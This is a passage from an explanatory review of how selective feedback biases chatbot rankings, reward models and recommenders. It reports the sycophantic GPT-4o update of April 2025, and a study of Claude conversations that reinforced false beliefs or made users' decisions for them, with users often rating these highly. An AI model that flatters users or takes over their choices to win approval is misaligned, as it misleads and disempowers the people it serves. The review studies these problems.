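| Odds with each tie as half a win | 1.86 | 1.61 |

Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties turns a lead of 120 Elo points into one of 159. If the voters who called a tie had been forced to choose, 16.7% of all voters would have moved to the stronger chatbot and 13.3% to the weaker one, bringing the totals to 66.7% and 33.3%. So voters who lean towards the stronger chatbot give a verdict 75% of the time (50 out of 66.7), but those who lean towards the weaker one do so only 60% of the time, which means the verdicts are missing not at random. Davidson's model fits a situation in which both groups call a tie equally often, so the verdicts are missing at random once the analyst knows which two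 chatbots were competing. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the difference as structural, in that Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from which chatbot it is, and Rao and Kupper's does not.

An analyst cannot tell from the votes on a single pair of chatbots which statistical model is right. If one chatbot wins 50% of the votes, loses 20% and ties 30%, Davidson's formula fits perfectly with strengths of 2.5 to 1. With many pairs and one shared ν, the two models make different predictions, so an analyst can compare how well they fit. In one such test, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than simple rules such as splitting or ignoring ties, though the contestants were machine-learning algorithms and no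 people voted.

The chance of a tie on Arena also depends on the prompt, which a single ν for the whole site cannot represent. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used a language model to rate the difficulty and objectivity of the prompts in 3,000 Arena comparisons. Ties were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, presumably because both chatbots got the answer right.

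Whether ties are counted seems to matter little for the order of the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu computed ratings with ties as half wins and again from decisive votes alone, and the two sets correlated at 0.999. Dropping ties could still exaggerate the gaps between chatbots, because stretching every gap by the same factor would not change the correlation. Closely matched chatbots can also change places easily. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of votes was enough to change the top-ranked model, although they searched for the votes that would have the most effect.

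### Reward models trained only on clear winners

The size of a gap matters more in a reward model, because developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Yet they often discard tied pairs before training the reward model. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) excludes ties from the training data of a reward model for music. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 3,600 comparisons of legal answers labelled by another language model, discarded the ties and kept 1,220.

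Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how reward models score pairs that people call tied or disagree about. They trained reward models on each of two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair. When two answers are tied, a Bradley-Terry reward model should give the one it scores higher close to a 50% chance of being preferred. On one dataset, MultiPref, that probability averaged 79% when annotators agreed on a winner and 66% when most of them called a tie. Skywork, a larger reward model from other developers, averaged 84% and 76%. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority verdict lowered the average for ties to 58%, but also lowered the average for agreed winners to 67%.

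Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. The reward models scored these disputed pairs about as decisively as the agreed ones, and using a small gap between scores to detect disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a spread of possible rewards for each answer and learns from ties as well as wins. Their model picked the preferred answer 66% of the time, compared with 53% for an earlier model of this kind that ignored ties. The two models also differ in other ways, so ties may explain only part of the improvement.

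Chen, Yang and colleagues tested ties more directly in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When they added pairs of nearly equal quality to the training data and marked the slightly better text as the winner, the model's translations and summaries got worse. When they replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's and marked the same pairs as ties, performance did not suffer. However, they identified these pairs using automatic scores rather than human votes. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which proposed a similar change for reward models, also lacked human-labelled ties, citing the cost of collecting them.

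More recent work on video has kept some ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model with tie as a third outcome, which pulls the scores of tied videos together. *SoliReward* (2025) adds pairs of two good videos to stop the reward model from inflating the differences between them. It leaves out pairs of two bad videos because treating those as equal would make the model worse at telling videos apart. *RENEW* (2026), however, used an automatic judge in three simple puzzle environments to compare discarding ties with counting them as 50-50 outcomes. The differences were small and did not consistently favour either method.

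Developers who replace voters with a language model may get few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged single-turn Arena comparisons and called only 4.25% of them ties, even though the tie category included pairs where both answers were poor.

### Voters who became harder to please

In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's ratings, a vote for "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, just like a tie. But a voter who chooses it is comparing the answers with what they think a chatbot should be able to do, and that standard can change. To find out whether it had, the researchers took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated releases that vendors keep fixed. They compared each pair's verdicts only with verdicts on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better models could not change which models voters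 were judging.

Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters did not become worse at telling the models apart. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend up or down. They had chosen it less and less often during 2023, but there were few votes then.

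Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise. Adjusting for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length reduced it only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. But the log does not include the prompts' text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical questions.

Rejections also rose within individual voters, which a change in who was voting, such as from enthusiasts in 2023 to sceptics in 2024, cannot explain. The log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address. Among the 24,508 voters followed for at least a month, rejections by the same voter rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with a wide margin of error because only 11,642 votes qualified. Some codes may cover a whole household or office, so some of these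 comparisons may involve more than one person.

Each month's newcomers were also stricter than the last, with people 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject a given pair on their first recorded vote. They may have already used better chatbots elsewhere, or a different kind of person may have been arriving.

None of these comparisons includes people who left without voting. Rejections could have risen from 15.5% to 23.3% without any change in opinion if visitors who did not think both answers were bad gradually became about 40% less likely to vote, relative to those who did. That is a large shift, and it would also have reduced the share of ties by about 0.4 points a month. The measured fall was 0.09 points, but the margin of error includes 0.4. A rise in rejections by the same voter does not rule out this explanation either, because that person might vote only when annoyed.

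Whatever the cause, the site's overall figures did not show how much the models had improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested a correction. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. The average rise in rejections fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works if voters become stricter about all models to a similar degree, and it requires the site to keep offering some old models. Developers who combine "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years may need a similar correction, even when the labels rate single answers.

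### Training on what visitors ask

Developers whose models appear on Arena can collect visitors' prompts and train on them. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, tested how this training affects a model's performance. They trained three copies of a Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

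| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues call this a relative gain of 112% and see a risk of overfitting, where a model improves on Arena's questions without improving in general. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the result does not show that Arena scores would rise.

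They are right that the experiment did not measure Arena scores. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena prompts. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of harm, since the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn much about what Arena's visitors want without learning anything that helps on an academic exam. Visitors repeat prompts often enough to make old ones useful. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

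### When the same aim shapes the prompt and the preference

Even if every visitor voted and the analysts kept every vote, a reward model trained on the results could still go wrong, because people who write different prompts may also want different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who are more likely than other people to ask about niche topics and to prefer answers full of technical detail. Expertise is a confounder here, a hidden characteristic of the person that influences both the prompt and the preference. The prompts and votes alone are not enough to determine whether technical detail suits the topic or only the people who usually ask about it.

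Suppose doctors write 90 of every 100 questions about drug interactions and patients write the other 10. Eight in ten doctors prefer a technical answer, and eight in ten patients prefer a plain one. The technical answer gets 74 votes, 72 from doctors and 2 from patients, so the reward model learns to favour it, which is accurate for the people who voted. But if a pharmacy offers the chatbot to its customers, most of them will get the kind of answer they like less.

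Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. One contains requests for help, with answers judged for helpfulness, and the other contains attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, with answers judged for harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels for each pair of answers under the opposite aim. Using these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched the judge's aim, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

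With a 100% match, all three reward models did well on new pairs of the matching kind. On mismatched pairs, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness, their accuracy was just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Positivity failed because no judge in the training data had applied the helpfulness standard to a harmful request. Accuracy improved as the match became looser and when the reward model had a separate output for each aim. It improved further when training discouraged the model from using features of the text that revealed the aim, but neither change to the model solved the problem at 100%.

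The researchers told these reward models each judge's aim, which Arena does not collect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their preferences, or inferring their aims from background information or earlier conversations. They prefer assigning prompts to people at random, which breaks the link between the prompts a person judges and what that person wants. On Arena, that would mean asking a patient to judge answers to a cardiologist's question. Some patients would have no real preference but would vote anyway, like the survey respondents in Ghafouri and colleagues' review who answered questions they had no view on.

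## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude both let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, but most users usually ignore the buttons. Each click records one person's opinion of a single answer, usually given while they were trying to get something done, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters choose between two answers. Developers use the clicks to compare versions of a chatbot and sometimes to train it.

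### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff had noticed the problem, and that night they changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

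During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

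A new signal can have this effect even if the old one still works perfectly. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If clicks make up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give its real weights.

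The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users, and later called that the wrong decision.

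The A/B test was a weaker check than it sounds because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of evidence used to reward the model in training. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but not the users within each group who click. If flattery affects who clicks, the flattering version can score better even when users as a whole like it no more than the old one. The tests also covered side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but OpenAI did not report the result for each measure.

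This incident is limited evidence about the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update changed several things at once. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the clicks and compare the two, and it reported no such comparison.

### Taste or selection

If the clicks did push the model towards flattery, one possible reason is that users in general prefer agreeable answers, in which case the clicks represent them accurately. The other is selection bias, where people who enjoy flattery are more likely to click than people who dislike it. OpenAI's account does not distinguish between these explanations.

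The clicks alone cannot separate them either. Suppose 10,000 users see a candid version of a chatbot and 6,000 like it. If 2% of the users who like it and 2% of the rest click a button, the candid version gets 120 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, or 60% positive. Another 10,000 users see a flattering version, and 75% of their clicks are thumbs up. The table shows two ways that could happen.

| Flattering version | Taste | Selection |
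|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Chance of a click from someone who likes it | 2% | 2.5% |
| Chance of a click from someone who dislikes it | 2% | 1.25% |
| Thumbs up | 150 | 150 |
| Thumbs down | 50 | 50 |

In the selection column, users like the flattering version no more than the candid one, but some who dislike it don't click thumbs-down because the chatbot is so friendly. A random audit of 400 users of the flattering version would show which explanation is right, since about 300 would approve if the cause was taste and about 240 if it was selection. A pop-up that users can close would not work, because they could again choose whether to rate.

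If ratings favor flattery only because they come from an unrepresentative sample, a more representative sample would fix the problem, and a statistical correction might. But if users generally like flattery, ratings from every user would still reward it, so the developer would have to value something besides immediate approval.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That addresses users' taste, or at least their taste at the moment of clicking. OpenAI's later plan to test for sycophancy before each release should help whether the cause was users' taste or which users clicked, since such tests need not depend on who clicks. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving feedback, but a second group of volunteers would not show how the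 users who click differ from everyone else.

### Who clicks, and how often

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant used inside Google. They sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks. These developers had about 6,300 conversations and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 of them, or 2%. Only 0.6% of individual turns received a rating.

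Many people who give feedback, however, say they give it often. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The survey sought people who had given feedback, and 84% of respondents had done so through the chatbot's interface. Of the 400 who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Faulty memory may have inflated that figure, and someone who rated only one answer in a long session could fairly count that session. Even so, a small group of frequent raters could supply much of the feedback data.

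Cooper and Zafiroglu asked only the 152 people who had also written comments for their reasons, so the survey provides less evidence about why people click. Their most common motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting a fault and suggesting a feature. Social or ethical concerns were much less common. Many respondents knew the technology well: 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, and 21% worked or had worked in the field. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have clicked a thumb. These figures may not hold for ChatGPT's users in general, because the respondents were themselves volunteers, recruited through social media, technical forums and a paid survey site.

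Another 78 respondents explained why they had not given feedback. Of these, 27 had not known they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. This suggests that users who give no feedback are often satisfied, although people who disliked ChatGPT enough to stop using it were unlikely to answer a survey about it.

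### Judging the messages that nobody rated

The best way to learn what clicks leave out is to have the same people judge both rated and unrated messages. Researchers at Meta did this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot the company released to the American public in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that 31% of its users clicked a thumb at least once and that 19% of conversations contained a click. They then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the chatbot's messages as good or bad, with three people judging each message. The thumbs-down figure below combines the results for the four reasons users could give, weighted by how often they gave each one.

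| Users' reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down | 55,798 | 48.8% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |

Users gave a thumbs-up to 48% of the messages they rated. Crowdworkers approved of 68% of those messages and 82% of all messages. Of the 34-point gap between the users' 48% and the crowdworkers' 82%, about 20 points came from users judging the same messages more harshly and about 14 from which messages users chose to rate.

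The same figures give the response probabilities, which are usually unknown. Users rated about 3.3% of the messages that crowdworkers thought good and 6.8% of those they thought bad. Bad messages were about twice as likely to be rated, as one would expect if judgements are missing not at random, but recorded features such as the topic might explain the difference. The crowdworkers were also reading other people's conversations, so they may have missed faults that were obvious to the person who had asked the question.

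### How Claude's users rated disempowering conversations

BlenderBot's users clicked thumbs down slightly more often than thumbs up, but 79.8% of the ratings in a large sample from Claude's users were thumbs up. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, sampling about 43,000 a month except in the incomplete last month. The monthly share of thumbs up ranged from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July and October 2025.

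These percentages do not measure how many users were satisfied. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who click are a self-selected group and may rate mostly the conversations that went notably well or notably badly. A simple relation shows how much this could matter:

satisfied / dissatisfied = (thumbs up / thumbs down) × (click rate of the dissatisfied / click rate of the satisfied)

Claude receives about four thumbs-up ratings for every thumbs-down. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to click, the true share of satisfied users would be 89%, and if satisfied users were twice as likely to click, it would be 66%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a larger distortion, in a system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%.

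Sharma and colleagues studied how people rate conversations that could leave them with less control over their lives. They used a language model to look for three kinds of risk. A chatbot might strengthen a false belief, for example by agreeing that a user's relatives are spying on them. It might make moral judgements for the user, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Or it might make personal decisions for them, such as by writing their messages to someone they are dating. For all three, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

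This resembles OpenAI's remark about agreeable answers, and the same two explanations apply. Users may like being told they are right, or those who feel uneasy about the advice may leave without rating it. The researchers had no ratings from users who left without giving one, and could not see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief or acted on it, perhaps because these users did not know they had been misled. But ratings were well below average when users had let the chatbot decide what to do or what was right and the conversation showed signs of harm. These signs often included regret, such as a user wishing they had never sent a message that Claude wrote. Users who regret a message the next day, however, may never return to the conversation. When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT, users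 also could not change a rating after submitting it.

Selection also makes it hard to interpret changes over time. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025, especially after May. Claude's behaviour or its users may have changed, but Sharma and colleagues point out that better models also give people fewer basic failures to complain about. If people complain less about broken code, personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even when they are no more frequent. Software development did decline as a share of rated conversations.

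A reward model does not necessarily have the same bias as raw clicks. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over. Picking its highest-scoring answer from up to 32 candidates barely changed how often answers were disempowering. This is better than rewarding the chatbot for taking over, but it would not correct a chatbot that already did so.

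### Feedback in users' own words

People also react to answers in their next message, and they do this far more often than they click a button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the Google developers' messages. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, so roughly 8% expressed a reaction, over 13 times the share with a click. The model's labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases checked.

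The negative messages outnumbered the positive ones by about 7 to 1, while Claude's clicks were 4 to 1 positive. The products, the users and the reasons for responding all differ. To get a better answer, a developer whose code still fails has to say so, but a developer whose code works can leave without replying. A company that switched from clicks to written reactions would get more feedback, but with a different selection bias.

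Praise can also be a poor guide to quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations, one from Chatbot Arena. In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, mostly corrections, rephrased requests and demands for more detail. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. A model trained to repeat praised responses would learn from those exchanges too.

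Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had objected to, using each user's feedback, and trained a model on the rewritten answers. This helped on short test questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such mixed results come partly from how researchers measure improvement. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out those that reflected only one person's wishes, and asked two models to revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. According to an automatic check, the larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it, and the smaller model 26% and 53%.

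In some cases, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. A separate language model, asked which revision was better in these cases, chose the corrected one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. An evaluation that relies on such a judge could easily make feedback look useless.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these numbers suggest, because human checkers agreed poorly with the automatic check. The check also asked whether a revision addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors and knew what needed fixing. In that experiment, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. But the complaints were artificial too, so the experiment shows how much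 accurate feedback can help but doesn't measure how often users provide it.

### Why developers use the clicks anyway

Feedback buttons collect many judgements with little effort. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if one in a thousand clicked once a week, the company would get 500,000 judgements a week. These come from people with real problems, including problems the developer did not think to test. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the sycophancy episode was how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

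Users' clicks contain information, but having many of them does not make up for selection and careless clicking. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on a pool of about 94,000 clicks from BlenderBot's users and another on about 23,000 crowdworker labels. The first agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages and the second on 88.8%. Using both, after removing users whose clicks looked unreliable, raised agreement slightly, to 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers' labels, since other crowdworkers supplied the answers counted as correct, but a developer who can afford paid labels would probably gain little here by adding clicks.

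The clicks are more useful for finding faults than for measuring quality. To estimate what share of answers are good, a developer needs to know which users didn't click, but to find errors, the developer can check conversations that got a thumbs-down. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when it realised that the update had gone wrong.

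## Song ratings: what people choose to rate against a random sample

In the BlenderBot comparison, users and crowdworkers judged by different standards. A study of music listeners avoided this problem by collecting the same people's ratings of both songs they chose to rate and songs picked at random. The listeners used LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where they could rate the current song from one to five stars and so influence what their station played.

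*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which 35,786 American listeners took part over three weeks in August and September 2006. Each participant answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000. They saw the artist and title and could play a 30-second clip. Yahoo already had the ratings these people had given songs on the list during ordinary listening. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants with at least ten such ratings.

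Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. The researchers also measured how much the two sets of ratings for each song differed, using the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, and found a median of 0.875 bits. If people could only like or dislike a song, a difference of that size could mean that 69% liked it in one set and 31% in the other.

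The difference comes mainly from which songs people rated, rather than from people being stricter in a survey than when listening to the radio. About 1,700 ratings in the survey happened to be for songs that the same person had already rated, and the two ratings agreed well. Few datasets allow this check, because the same people must make the same kind of judgement both with and without a choice of what to judge.

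### Which songs listeners rated

The questionnaire asked people how often they rated songs they hated, disliked, felt neutral about, liked or loved. The table compares their answers with the researchers' estimates of how often songs of each star value had a recorded rating, with "hate" as one star and "love" as five.

| Opinion of the song | Said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance of a rating on record |
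|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 93.9% | 22.5% |

People said they rated songs they hated slightly more readily than songs they liked, yet a five-star song was 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a recorded rating. This is probably because they seldom heard songs they would hate, since their stations played what they had rated highly, though it is possible that their memories were faulty. The response probability here is the chance of hearing a song multiplied by the chance of rating it once heard, and the radio service influenced the chance of hearing it.

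Probabilities like these can badly distort an average. If a listener's true opinions of the 1,000 songs were spread evenly from one star to five, the true average would be 3.0, but the recorded ratings would average 4.4, and two-thirds of them would be five stars.

Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions do not prove that the ratings are missing not at random, since a richer model of people's tastes might explain the differences. But they consider the evidence compelling when combined with the questionnaire, in which 65% of people said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The random-sample results may not hold for occasional listeners or obscure music, because participants volunteered by clicking a link in the player and every song on the list already had at least 500 ratings.

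### Predicting ratings of random songs

To measure how much the skew harms predictions, the researchers trained models on about 218,000 ratings that 10,000 listeners had chosen to give, then tested them on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. One model sorted listeners into groups with similar tastes and ignored the missing ratings. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding more groups made them slightly worse, even though the model fitted the chosen ratings better.

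The researchers then added the five response probabilities from the table to the model, so that a missing rating counted as evidence that the listener would probably not have given the song five stars. The average error fell by 41%, to 0.71 stars.

The researchers estimated those five probabilities from 400 participants they had left out of the test. For each star value, they divided the share of all listener-song pairs that had a recorded rating of that value by the share of random ratings with that value. When the model could adjust the probabilities, with these estimates only as a guide, it still beat the uncorrected model but did much worse than when the estimates were fixed. It tended to infer that nearly all the missing ratings were two stars.

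Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, extended the tests using a public version of the data, with 15,400 listeners, about 250,000 ratings of songs they chose and 54,000 ratings of random songs. Models that accounted for how listeners chose which songs to rate predicted ratings of random songs better than a similar model that did not, but the model that ignored this choice was better at predicting ratings of the chosen songs. A company that tests its models only on ratings of chosen songs could therefore pick the wrong model for recommending songs that people have not yet heard.

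### Dividing each error by its response probability

Marlin and Zemel's models describe people's tastes and their rating habits together. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, separate the two, which lets engineers keep an ordinary prediction model and change only the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Their method applies inverse-propensity weighting to the model's errors. For each of N listener-song pairs, let e be the model's error, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true rating. As before, R is 1 if the rating is on record and 0 if it is not, and p is the response probability. The loss is

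weighted loss = (1/N) × Σ (R × e / p)

If the values of p are right, this is unbiased for the same reason as the weighted average of chatbot answers:

expected weighted loss = (1/N) × Σ (p × e / p) = (1/N) × Σ e

The result is the loss engineers would compute if every listener had rated every song. Schnabel and colleagues used this loss to train a matrix factorisation model, which gives each listener and song a short list of numbers and predicts high ratings where the two lists match. On Yahoo's randomly selected songs, the mean squared error was 1.89 without weights and 0.99 with them.

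Weighting also matters when engineers compare finished models. Schnabel and colleagues simulated film ratings in which people mostly rated films they liked, then scored two sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films. The other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, so its average error was much smaller, at 0.026 stars against 0.102. On the recorded ratings alone, the second set looked worse, with an error of 0.173 against 0.011. The weighted estimates matched the true errors, although the researchers knew the exact response probabilities because they had set them.

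### How one rare rating can dominate

An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be far off in any one dataset. Suppose a listener could rate 100 songs. For 99 of them, p is 0.5 and the model's squared error is 1. For the other song, p is 0.01 and the squared error is 4, so the true average squared error is 1.03.

In 99 datasets out of 100, the rare song has no rating, and the weighted estimate is about 0.99. In the other one, the song contributes 4/0.01 = 400 to a total of about 499, and the estimate rises to 4.99. That single rating makes up 80% of the loss, so training concentrates on that song. The variance of a pair's contribution is e² × (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for each common song and 1,584 for the rare one, so the rare song accounts for 94% of the variance.

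A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any p below a chosen floor τ with τ. With τ at 0.1, the rare song contributes 40 when it has a rating, and the estimate rises only to 1.39. But the estimates now average 0.994 instead of 1.03, so clipping has introduced some bias. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains that a τ of 0 leaves the weights unchanged and a τ of 1 removes the correction.

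Setting p too high is usually safer than setting it too low. In this example, setting it too high lowers the estimate by at most 0.04, the rare song's entire contribution. If engineers set p to 0.001 when it is really 0.01, the estimate will be 0.36 too high on average, and the error grows without limit as they set p closer to zero. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) also found, in simulated experiments on learning from clicks, that overestimating small response probabilities was tolerable but underestimating them could be harmful.

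Schnabel and colleagues also describe dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs. In the dataset where the rare song has a rating, this lowers the estimate from 4.99 to about 2.5, but the method introduces a small bias.

### Adding predictions for the missing ratings

The doubly robust estimator, which *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) adapted for ratings, adds a second model that predicts the first model's error on every pair, including those without a rating. If ê is that predicted error and p̂ the estimated response probability, the loss is

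doubly robust loss = (1/N) × Σ [ê + R × (e − ê) / p̂]

The formula starts from the predicted errors and uses the recorded ratings to correct them. Since R equals 1 with probability p, the average bias for each pair is

bias = (ê − e) × (1 − p/p̂)

The bias is zero if either the predicted error or the response probability is right, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is the product of two small numbers.

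Suppose the second model predicts an error of 3 for the rare song, when the true error is 4. The song then contributes 3 when it has no rating and 103 when it has one, so the estimate varies much less than with weighting alone. If engineers set p̂ to 0.02 when the true probability is 0.01, the song contributes 3.5 on average, compared with 2 under weighting alone.

Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) show in *StableDR* that the bias and variance of doubly robust methods can still grow without limit as response probabilities become very small. They also warn that these methods rely more on extrapolation.

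The guarantee also fails if the same cause makes both models wrong, which can happen when judgements are missing not at random. In the earlier example where overseers avoided bad answers as well as difficult ones, weighting by difficulty gave an estimate of 75% when the true share of good answers was 65%. A second model trained on the same judgements would predict that 60% of hard answers were good, because 60% of the judged ones were. The doubly robust estimate would still be 75%.

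### Where the response probabilities came from

For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues avoided this trap by making each weight depend on the rating itself. By Bayes' rule,

p(r stars) = (share of recorded ratings with r stars) × (share of pairs with a rating) / (share of all true ratings with r stars)

Engineers can calculate the first two shares from the recorded data, but not the last, because it includes songs that nobody rated. Schnabel and colleagues estimated it from 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700, and tested on the rest. With the probabilities Marlin and colleagues found, a one-star rating would count 16 times as much as a five-star rating. This weighting handles one form of data missing not at random, but it assumes that all songs with the same star value are equally likely to be rated, whoever the listener is.

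*Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2019) tested how much those random ratings matter by training the same kind of model with different response probabilities. The ranking score in the table measures how well the model orders each listener's top three random songs. The best possible score is 1.

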